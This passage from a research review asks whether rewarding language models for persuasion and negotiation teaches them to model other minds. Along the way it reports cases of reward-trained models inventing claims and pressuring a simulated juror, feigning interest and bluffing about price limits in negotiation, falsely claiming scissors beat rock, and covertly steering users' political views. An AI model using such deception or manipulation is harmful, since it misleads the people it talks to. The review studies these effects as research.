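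Acceptance was 63.9% for identity threat, 60.0% for entrenched belief, 40.9% for autonomy resistance and 23.5% for ambivalent avoidance. On ambivalent avoidance, the trained persuader did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5. The persuader could produce this pattern by following a routine that suits the first two types, or by diagnosing every type skillfully if some types are harder to persuade. The order also depends on which model plays the listener. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played it, identity threat went from the easiest type to the hardest, although the two rarest types had only eight scenarios each.

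The persuader's success carried over to new listeners. On 60 of the scenarios, it achieved full acceptance in 52% with its training listener, 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. No untrained persuader exceeded 23%, 38% and 28% respectively. The transfer is substantial, but a persuader could also achieve it by learning a routine that works on most listeners. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the other trained persuaders on the new listeners, so the belief reward may not be what caused the transfer.

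A more informative test would change only the listener's hidden type and check whether the persuader's arguments change to match. Researchers could also tell the persuader the type. If acceptance then rose sharply, the persuader had not been inferring the type on its own. ToMAP has a similar control, in which the extra information helped.

### Habits that work on most listeners

A reward for changing beliefs can also teach habits that need little knowledge of the listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The main reward was the rise in a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction. With a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, training increased the four-billion-parameter model's average rise from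 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.90.

Meanwhile, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also pressured the juror more, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". It invented more claims even in two settings it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't favour them over dishonest ones. When Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest and coercive strategies, the model used them less than half as often, but training then increased its effect on the juror by only 27%. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from these strategies.

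Some of the models' invented claims seem to be mistakes about the evidence rather than attempts to mislead. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions had. Such mistakes are not evidence of mentalizing, because unlike deception, they don't require a model to understand that the listener will believe something false. After the models were trained to recognise invented claims almost perfectly, they still used dishonest and coercive strategies nearly as much as before.

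More varied training partners might encourage a persuader to adapt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same court records to compare two kinds of training. Some persuaders met only listeners told to follow Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. Others met a mixture that included listeners who cling to their earlier opinions or overreact to evidence. When the persuaders were tested on a mixture of listeners, the varied training raised the average effect, compared with the uniform training, from 0.406 to 0.455 for the Llama persuader and from 0.397 to 0.443 for the Qwen persuader. The Mistral persuader barely improved.

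These gains seem more likely to come from stronger arguments that work on everyone, which the models had to find to persuade difficult listeners, than from telling listeners apart. The Llama and Qwen persuaders with varied training also did better on Bayesian listeners than the persuaders trained only on that type, scoring 0.491 against 0.454 for Llama and 0.493 against 0.431 for Qwen. If varied training had only taught them to recognise different types, it should not have given them an advantage with Bayesian listeners.

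### Can a simulated listener stand in for a person?

The listeners in all these experiments are language models, and their stated beliefs may not match how people would respond. Han and colleagues asked human experts to read 100 of ToMAP's conversations and judge the listener's final attitude on the five-point scale. The experts chose the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings fit what the listener said, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded a person. Liu and colleagues have not tested PROBE-RPO with people, and no study has checked whether people find its listeners' hidden profiles realistic.

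In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) made a more direct comparison using ChangeMyView, where people mark the replies that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the original poster and one that had not, and asked eight models to judge each reply as if they were the poster. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, with GPT-5.5 highest.

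This is a hard test, because the models knew only what the posters had written, and other people might not have done much better. But some of the differences were systematic. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional appeals, which made up only 1% of the replies, persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%.

The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. So when a persuader trained on a Qwen listener succeeds with GPT-5.6 Luna, it may be appealing to preferences that language models share. Even a persuader with a perfect model of its training listener might have learned little about how people change their minds.

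In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people talk to GPT-5 and report their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. A language model judge rated how human the listeners in such conversations seemed, giving real people 80.0 out of 100 and ordinary simulated listeners 64.7.

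Moore and colleagues also built a listener that keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after every message. A language model gave it a score of 81.3, which is only indirect evidence of realism. When a naive persuader argued with each listener, the ordinary simulated listener moved 0.076 towards the persuader's position, while this structured listener moved 0.069 away from it. The choice of listener also changed which leading models ranked as the most persuasive, so it could change what a persuader learns from its reward.

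More precise instructions can make simulated listeners more realistic. Cheng and colleagues estimated how judges in the Old Bailey records had weighed evidence and gave models the resulting equations to follow. Claude Sonnet 4 then matched the historical verdicts 80.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% when it had only a description of the judge's character. But the equations didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the simulated listener used to train ToMAP.

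## Can a model persuade people without reasoning about their minds?

A persuader might succeed with real people without having worked out what they think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game called MindGames to control how much a persuader had to find out about its listener. They wanted to measure "planning theory of mind", which means planning what to say to someone by using an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

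### A game that punishes saying too much

In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect three things, such as ocean energy, marine life and coastal incomes, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

Suppose the target likes energy and marine life and doesn't care about incomes. It knows that proposal C would produce more energy. It doesn't know that C would harm marine life, that A would help marine life, or that B would help marine life and produce more energy. If each effect the target likes counts as 1 and each opposite effect as −1, the proposals score as follows.

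| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| After hearing how A and C affect marine life | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| After hearing all four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader that wants the target to choose A has to disclose the facts about A and C and keep quiet about B. Disclosing the same two facts to a target that disliked marine life would backfire. The persuader can see what the target likes and knows in the REVEALED condition, but has to ask in the HIDDEN condition.

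A persuader that disclosed n facts at random, with possible repeats, would win with probability

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

### From a program to real opinions

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in three experiments. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, believed whatever it heard and volunteered nothing. It changed its choice only when the facts favoured another proposal, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect. In the second, people played the target, with assigned likes and dislikes and a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, people judged the proposals by their own preferences, reported in a survey.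 The experiments involved 124, 152 and 79 human participants. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | HIDDEN | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| Program | REVEALED | 22% (199) | 65% (about 200) |
| Role-player | HIDDEN | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
| Role-player | REVEALED | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
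| Person with own preferences | HIDDEN | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |
| Person with own preferences | REVEALED | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |

When the target was a program, o3 did no better than chance if it had to discover the target's preferences (the HIDDEN condition), but it easily beat the human persuaders if it could see those preferences (the REVEALED condition). When the targets were people, o3 was significantly better than human persuaders in the REVEALED condition and not significantly different from them in the HIDDEN condition.

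o3 achieved this while asking human targets very little. The next table shows the average number of questions about what the target knew or wanted, and the average number of facts disclosed, in HIDDEN games.

| Target | Questions, humans | Questions, o3 | Facts, humans | Facts, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Role-player | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Person with own preferences | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

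In one of the published games against the program, o3 opened by arguing that proposal A would speed up AI development and increase public trust. It didn't ask about the target's preferences until its fourth message, when it learned that the target disliked both effects. With role-players, o3 asked more questions when it could already see the answers (2.2 per game) than when it couldn't (0.4), so it doesn't seem to have asked mainly to get information.

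The results with human targets are less certain than those with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 role-playing games and 224 of the 422 games with real preferences, because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences on record. The 94% comes from only 18 games. With the excluded games included, o3 significantly outperformed human persuaders in the HIDDEN condition with real preferences too, although some of those targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

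### Why people were easier to persuade

Moore and colleagues also worked out what the program would have chosen if it had heard the facts disclosed to the role-players. In the HIDDEN condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a human or o3. Humans and o3 must therefore both have persuaded people mostly by means that don't work on the program.

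This was not because the role-players reasoned badly, since they never made a worse choice than the program would have and made a better one in 19% of games. It was partly because of how they handled ties. In the example above, a target that hears only that A helps marine life will rate A and C equally. The program then keeps its original choice, but a person may go along with the persuader. A persuader that disclosed facts at random would therefore win more than 7.5% of games against people, so beating that figure is not strong evidence of skill.

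The persuader also didn't need to ask people what they wanted, because they volunteered it, for instance by asking which option was best for the environment. People were open to arguments about their values too. In one game, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which gives someone who likes such controls a reason to like them less.

Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when the target was a person than when it was the program. They had shown with the program that they could find out what a target wanted and use it, but they mostly didn't do so when they could persuade without it. Success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence of mentalizing, even when the persuader is human. If a trainer rewarded o3 for persuading such people, o3 could already earn much of the reward by stating many facts and asking almost nothing, and training would reinforce that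 habit.

### Many facts and little tailoring

The largest experiments on AI persuasion also suggest that stating many facts works well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

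Researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This method uses a belief-based reward to choose replies without retraining the model that writes them. It increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

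Personalization helped little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training models or the reply selector on this information together with details such as age and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. This suggests that knowing more about a listener in advance adds little. Tailoring may still help, because even a model without the extra information could respond to what the person wrote during the conversation.

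Instructing models to provide facts and evidence produced an average change of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Prompts that asked models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's experiences, did worse than this basic instruction. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness also increased the number of claims that open models made.

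The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information increased its inaccurate claims without increasing its effect on opinions.

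In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 4.1, changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

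Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade better, including that a listener is more likely to come across the argument that suits them. If so, a persuader can partly make up for not knowing the listener by making more arguments. The persuader in the earlier example of sceptics and independents had to choose one message. With room for every argument, a persuader has less need to know who is listening, unless some of the arguments put the listener off. This can happen in MindGames, where the program being persuaded chooses a different proposal if the persuader discloses too many facts.

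Facts are less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies for persuading people to sign real petitions. Providing information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy, which let the model choose among the other seven during the conversation, increased signatures by 23.7 points. The next best, which helped people plan how they would act, increased them by 21.2 points. The model may have chosen well because it understood the person, but using a wider range of techniques could also explain the 2.5-point lead.

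All these people were paid to talk with a persuader, who can state many facts only if the listener stays to hear them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in which 3,160 people used an AI assistant for their own purposes. For some of them, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of the people in the stealth group.

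### Could o3 have been mentalizing anyway?

A model can infer what people want without asking them. In one published MindGames conversation, a person told o3 that ocean health mattered most. o3 replied that proposal B would create reefs and increase local biodiversity by more than 20%, a figure the game had not provided. The number of questions o3 asked doesn't measure this kind of tailoring.

The REVEALED results also show that o3 could use information about a target's preferences when it had it. Its score against the program rose from 6% to 65%, which generic rhetoric could not have achieved. ToMAP's persuader similarly improved when a separate module predicted its listener's attitudes. So o3's failure in the HIDDEN condition suggests that it lacked one part of mentalizing, a reliable way to find out what someone thinks, but not the ability to use that knowledge.

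Some models may be able to ask the right questions but not do so unless prompted. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o3's predecessor, o1-preview, on variants of the HIDDEN condition. Its success rate rose from about 20% to 60% when the prompt included an example of a successful game, and to 80% when the model had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing at each turn. It scored 78% in the ordinary REVEALED condition. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences didn't help. Each variant had only 20 games, but the gains are large enough to suggest that o1-preview had much of the ability but rarely used it.

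Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may also have failed because of limited memory or planning, or because it expected a more cooperative partner. The program used GPT-4o to recognise questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater had marked as disclosing a fact.

o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may plan better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, a study from June 2026, models had to create beliefs through actions instead of arguments. For example, Olivia had to end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop was in the break room when it was really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop. The study used 600 tasks in five settings, with up to three such goals at once, and some goals involved beliefs about beliefs.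 Six models attempted every task, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

Only GPT-5 outperformed people on the false-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 48% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%, while two older Claude Haiku models almost always failed. Both people and models succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. GPT-5 was about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 answered the questions correctly more than twice as often as it created the beliefs.

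This makes poor planning a less likely obstacle for newer models, but it doesn't show that they can discover what someone thinks. The characters follow every instruction and believe only what they see, so the tasks resemble the REVEALED condition. A model can also solve the simplest tasks by always showing someone an object, sending them away and moving it. GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, although the underlying tasks were the same, so it may have relied partly on associations with particular words.

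Tailoring could also matter more with listeners who are harder to persuade. Moore and colleagues expect humans might do better than o3 with people who weigh arguments carefully. The comparison with expert persuaders provides some evidence against this, at least for people who merely disagree. The models had instructions to use the same information-heavy strategy with everyone, yet 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. But people who disagree with a policy may still be easy to persuade, especially if they signed up for a paid conversation about it.

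### Tests that would separate the explanations

A persuader may tailor its arguments to a listener without asking any questions. To detect this, researchers could let it exchange a few messages with one listener, have it write its next argument for that person, and also show the argument to someone who holds the same opinion for different reasons. If the argument worked better on the intended listener, the persuader had picked up something useful about them. Equal success with both people would mean that it had gained nothing from what it learned about the first. Limiting the number of claims in each argument would prevent the persuader from covering every possible concern at once.

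Researchers could test whether a model can ask questions but doesn't by making it choose between asking and disclosing, as with o1-preview. If its score then rose to the level of the REVEALED condition, it already had the ability. If it asked the right questions and still failed, it couldn't use the answers. Researchers could also repeat the mismatched-argument test with listeners who read critically or whose reasons vary more, to see whether tailoring arguments to the listener helps more.

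Running these tests before and after training on a persuasion reward would show what the model learned from the reward. If it learned to mentalize, showing its arguments to the wrong person should weaken their effect more than it did before training. If it learned generally effective arguments, they should become more persuasive to everyone, and showing them to the wrong person should make no more difference than before.

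## Do skills learned from negotiation rewards transfer?

A persuader can win over many people by stating facts, without finding out what they want. Negotiation should leave less room for this, because both sides have to give something up. If a candidate cares most about where a job is and the recruiter cares most about salary, the candidate can accept less pay in exchange for the preferred location, but first has to work out what the recruiter wants. Negotiation rewards might therefore teach mentalizing that carries over to other negotiations.

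### Early negotiating agents

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these people, then used reinforcement learning to increase its score. They trained it against a frozen copy of the imitator because, when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language.

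Some of these agents pretended to be interested in items they didn't want. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats. It first offered its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the partner refused, the agent conceded the books, which were worthless to it, and asked for just the hats. It scored 10 and the partner scored 6.

Lewis and colleagues call this deception, which they say requires forming hypotheses about what the other agent believes. But an agent could produce the same conversation by following the rule "ask for more than you want, then give up whatever is worthless to you", which depends only on its own values. This agent also planned by generating ten possible messages, simulating how the conversation might continue after each, and sending the one with the highest expected score. It could therefore predict its partner's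 replies, but it had learned to do so by imitating human conversations, not from the reward.

The agents did much better with their training partner, the imitator, than with people. Against the imitator, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of conversations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitator tended to give in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

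Five years later, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate plans and alliances. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *SPIRAL* that Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning algorithm. Because its designers built in strategic reasoning about other players, its success doesn't show that a reward would produce such reasoning. The same is true of the Hanabi agents with ready-made belief models.

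### Six negotiation games

The most detailed evidence on transfer between negotiations comes from SocialRL, the system that Hua and colleagues built at Microsoft Research. They trained a separate copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each of six games:

- *Deal-or-No-Deal:* Lewis and colleagues' game of books, hats and balls.
- *CaSiNo:* two campers with different priorities divide food, water and firewood.
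- *Craigslist:* a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item.
- *Marketplace:* the model buys an item from a seller, and each side has a private price limit.
- *Job Interview:* a worker and a recruiter agree on salary, holiday, position, workplace and company.
- *Calendar:* the model schedules a meeting for its user with someone who prefers the opposite times.

All the rewards are outcome rewards between 0 and 1. In the two price games, the reward is the model's share of the available gain. In Calendar, the user's favourite time among those when both sides are free earns 1, and the least favourite earns 0. The other three games adjust for difficulty, because a score that is excellent when both sides want the same things may be poor when they don't. If z is the model's score as a fraction of the maximum, and m is the fraction it would get from a good deal that is also fair to the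 other side, then

reward = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This curve is steepest at m. If m is 0.6, raising z from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.29 to the reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.13. The software needs both sides' private values to calculate m, but the model sees only its own, so it has to infer the other side's from the conversation.

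Each specialist improved at its own game. The average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, the same as GPT-5.1's, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.708. The next table shows how every specialist did in every game, with its own game in bold.

| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
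| Deal-or-No-Deal | **0.656** | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | **0.503** | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | **0.583** | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | **0.594** | 0.373 | 0.161 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | **0.540** | 0.172 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | **0.838** |

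The largest transfer by far was between the two price games. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Calendar training, by contrast, lowered the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311 and roughly halved the Craigslist score. Job Interview training modestly raised scores in several games, with the largest gain in Calendar, from 0.301 to 0.373. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, and the study estimated error by repeating the tests but not the training.

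### Tactics or a general ability?

Two simple tactics could explain most of the transfer between the price games. One is anchoring, or opening with an extreme offer so that later offers seem reasonable. In Marketplace, the untrained buyer opened at 96% of the most it could pay, and the trained buyer at 36%. In Craigslist, the share of buyers' opening offers below their own target price rose from 3% to 78%. The other tactic is keeping the buyer's price limit or budget secret. In Marketplace, the untrained buyer revealed it in 62% of its opening messages, while the trained buyer almost never did. A buyer can use both tactics without learning anything about the seller.

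The price specialists didn't become better negotiators in general. Across the four games that aren't about price alone, the Craigslist specialist scored 0.017 lower on average than the untrained model, and the Marketplace specialist 0.045 lower. Both got worse at Job Interview, where working out what a counterpart wants matters for five separate issues. They should have improved most in that game if they had learned to do this.

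The reward also accounts for only part of the transfer. Reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the model at Craigslist, because the model so rarely tried a low opening offer that training had little to reinforce. Hua and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations. The fine-tuned model already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, so about 85% of the gain there came from imitating these examples. Reinforcement learning then slightly raised the Marketplace score, but the Calendar score fell from 0.375 to 0.266.

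Job Interview is the game most likely to have taught a broader skill. Its specialist also improved in Calendar and in both games about dividing items. The game has roughly 10,000 possible deals, so knowing the other side's priorities should be valuable. Yet the clearest changes in the model's behaviour concern its own priorities. When playing the worker, it held firm on position, workplace and company while bargaining over salary and holiday, and it secured its favourite workplace in about 70% of deals, up from 39%. Conceding only on what matters least to you is useful in many negotiations, and it doesn't require knowing what the other side wants.

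These scores may reflect habit as well as skill, so they might not rule out a general ability. A model might get better at understanding its counterparts but still lose points because a habit from its training game doesn't suit the new one. The Calendar specialist, for example, learned to turn down poor meeting times. It scheduled a meeting in 74% of games, compared with 92% for the Marketplace specialist, but got its user's favourite time more than twice as often. Turning down offers as readily might ruin a job negotiation.

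The defender could also point to a model that Hua and colleagues trained on all six games in turn. It scored 0.621 on Calendar after training on that game, then 0.733 after CaSiNo and 0.758 after Deal-or-No-Deal, with no further practice on Calendar. These figures come from a small set of scenarios that the researchers also used to choose which version of the model to keep, but the finished model still scored 0.742 in the main test, well above the Calendar specialist's 0.540. Dividing camping supplies has little in common with scheduling on the surface, so borrowed phrases or opening offers don't explain the gain as easily. It could still come from learning to hold out for what the model itself values. When the researchers used an order of games they expected to work badly, the average score across all six was 0.562 instead of 0.627. Skills that depend so much on the order of training look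 more like separate habits than one ability.

The two views differ on whether a specialist's offers depend on its counterpart. As with the persuaders, researchers could test this by changing only the counterpart, for example by switching its priority from salary to workplace, and checking whether the specialist offers different trades.

### Teaching a model to infer and anticipate

Hua and colleagues also directly taught the model to reason about its counterpart. At each turn, the model states what it thinks the other side wants (infer), makes its move (act) and predicts how the other side will respond (anticipate). Telling the untrained model to do this lowered its average score in four games from 0.454 to 0.353 and cut its score in Job Interview by more than half. The untrained model was right about its counterpart's preferences 62% of the time, but it predicted the counterpart's next action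 correctly only about 54% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 produce example negotiations with all three steps and fine-tuned the small model on them. A control model learned from GPT-5.2's moves without the reasoning. This experiment used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a separate model for each game, and the table shows the results.

| Game | Untrained | Moves only | Moves and reasoning |
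|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

The reasoning helped in every game, although Craigslist accounts for more than half of the total benefit. It also helped when one model learned all four games together, raising the average from 0.495 to 0.525. However, no control model learned from reasoning about something else, such as its own priorities, so some of the benefit may come from thinking before acting, whatever the thoughts are about.

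Training on the reasoning raised accuracy at predicting the next action by about 30 percentage points, but accuracy at inferring preferences rose only from 62% to between 63% and 71%. Trained models that better predicted the counterpart's next action also negotiated better, while their accuracy at inferring preferences had little relation to their results. Hua and colleagues conclude that a negotiator needs to know what the other side will do, as well as what it wants. This resembles the gap in SimpleToM, where models usually identified what a character was aware of but often failed to predict what the character would do.

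Three problems weaken the comparison between the two skills. Accuracy about preferences varied little between models, so it was unlikely to correlate strongly with any other measure. A model can also learn to predict actions from experience with similar counterparts, for example that they reject a first offer and accept the third, without attributing beliefs or desires to them. Finally, because the model predicts responses to its own moves, it may score better just by making moves whose responses are easy to predict.

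The experiment shows that a small model negotiates better after it learns from a stronger model how to reason about its counterpart, but not whether the reward for good deals teaches the same reasoning. Researchers could test this by measuring how well each specialist predicts its counterpart's next action before and after reinforcement learning.

### A buyer that learned from price alone

A larger model can learn to bargain without examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from Amazon listings. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and software prevented it from selling below cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was again its share of the available gain, which here was the difference between its budget and the seller's cost. The buyer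 received 0 if it failed to reach a deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, offered its whole budget by its second turn, and received a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25 and then $30, and falsely claimed that it could go no higher. It bought the cologne for $30 and received a reward of 0.79.

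The buyer's behaviour went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. In the first 12 rounds, its opening offers fell steeply. They then became so low that sellers often walked away, and the reward stopped rising. From about round 20, the buyer made slightly higher opening offers and reached more deals. After round 30, its opening offers fell again and conversations were longer, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to advanced persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned to raise its offers slowly, at a pace this seller would accept.

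The results carried over to other sellers. Training raised the buyer's average reward on new products from 0.013 to 0.766 with its training partner, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer earned 0.408, the untrained one −0.274 and GPT-5.4 itself 0.182. The trained buyer also earned more than GPT-5.4 from sellers told to beg, insult or refuse to budge, though it earned only 0.117 from the ones that refused to budge. But it closed deals in 75% of negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller, down from 92% with its training partner. Lewis and colleagues' agents also reached fewer deals with people than with their training partner.

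This is good evidence that the buyer's skill works with new partners, but weak evidence of mentalizing. Even when a product costs the seller more than the buyer's budget, and the buyer should walk away, it doesn't need to estimate the seller's cost. It only has to stay within its own budget, which it learned to do from the penalty in the first few rounds. A useful comparison would be a simple program that opens at a fixed fraction of the list price, raises its offer in fixed steps and calls the last one final. If this program earned nearly as much from GPT-5.4 as the trained buyer did, there would be little reason to think that the trained buyer models its sellers.

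What a model learns from such a reward also depends on how easily its partner gives in. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), models divided coins after each privately received a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins were worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand, and the players could exchange messages before proposing a split. Models that trained against copies of themselves reported their hands honestly but demanded all the coins. A seven-billion-parameter model that trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B sometimes claimed that its scissors beat rock, and its partner believed it and asked for less. When the frozen partner was a model that cooperated with cooperators and punished greed, the learner came to cooperate. Making the false claim about scissors requires no insight into the partner's beliefs, because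 the learner only has to discover that the claim increases its reward.

### Gains in general reasoning

Training on games can also improve a model's general reasoning, which makes gains in mentalizing harder to recognise. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by self-play on three games: tic-tac-toe, in which nothing is hidden; a three-card version of poker; and a negotiation in which players trade resources that each values differently. The table shows the average score on eight tests of math, science and general knowledge, and the win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Truth and Deception, a game the model had not practised. In that game, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other.

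| Trained on | Reasoning tests | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0 | 49.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 79.9 |
| Poker | 43.4 | 81.6 |
| Negotiation | 40.0 | 82.8 |
| All three | 44.5 | 84.0 |

Training on negotiation raised the win rate at deception from 49.6% to 82.8%, but training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden preferences or conversation, produced over 90% of the same gain. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something the games share, such as planning ahead or following the required format. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model won 75.5% without any training on these games.

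The remaining difference of 2.9 points might reflect a social skill. When the specialists played Truth and Deception against each other, the negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 48.7% and the poker specialist 45.4%. The negotiation specialist's advantage is small, and training on poker, which also has hidden information, did not produce one. Hidden-role games test such skills more directly, because players have to deceive and detect deception throughout.

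The gains in general reasoning depended on the opponent. When a model trained on poker against a frozen Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its average on the reasoning tests was 33.4, slightly lower than before training. Self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a fixed opponent lets the model exploit particular weaknesses, while an opponent that keeps improving forces it to reason.

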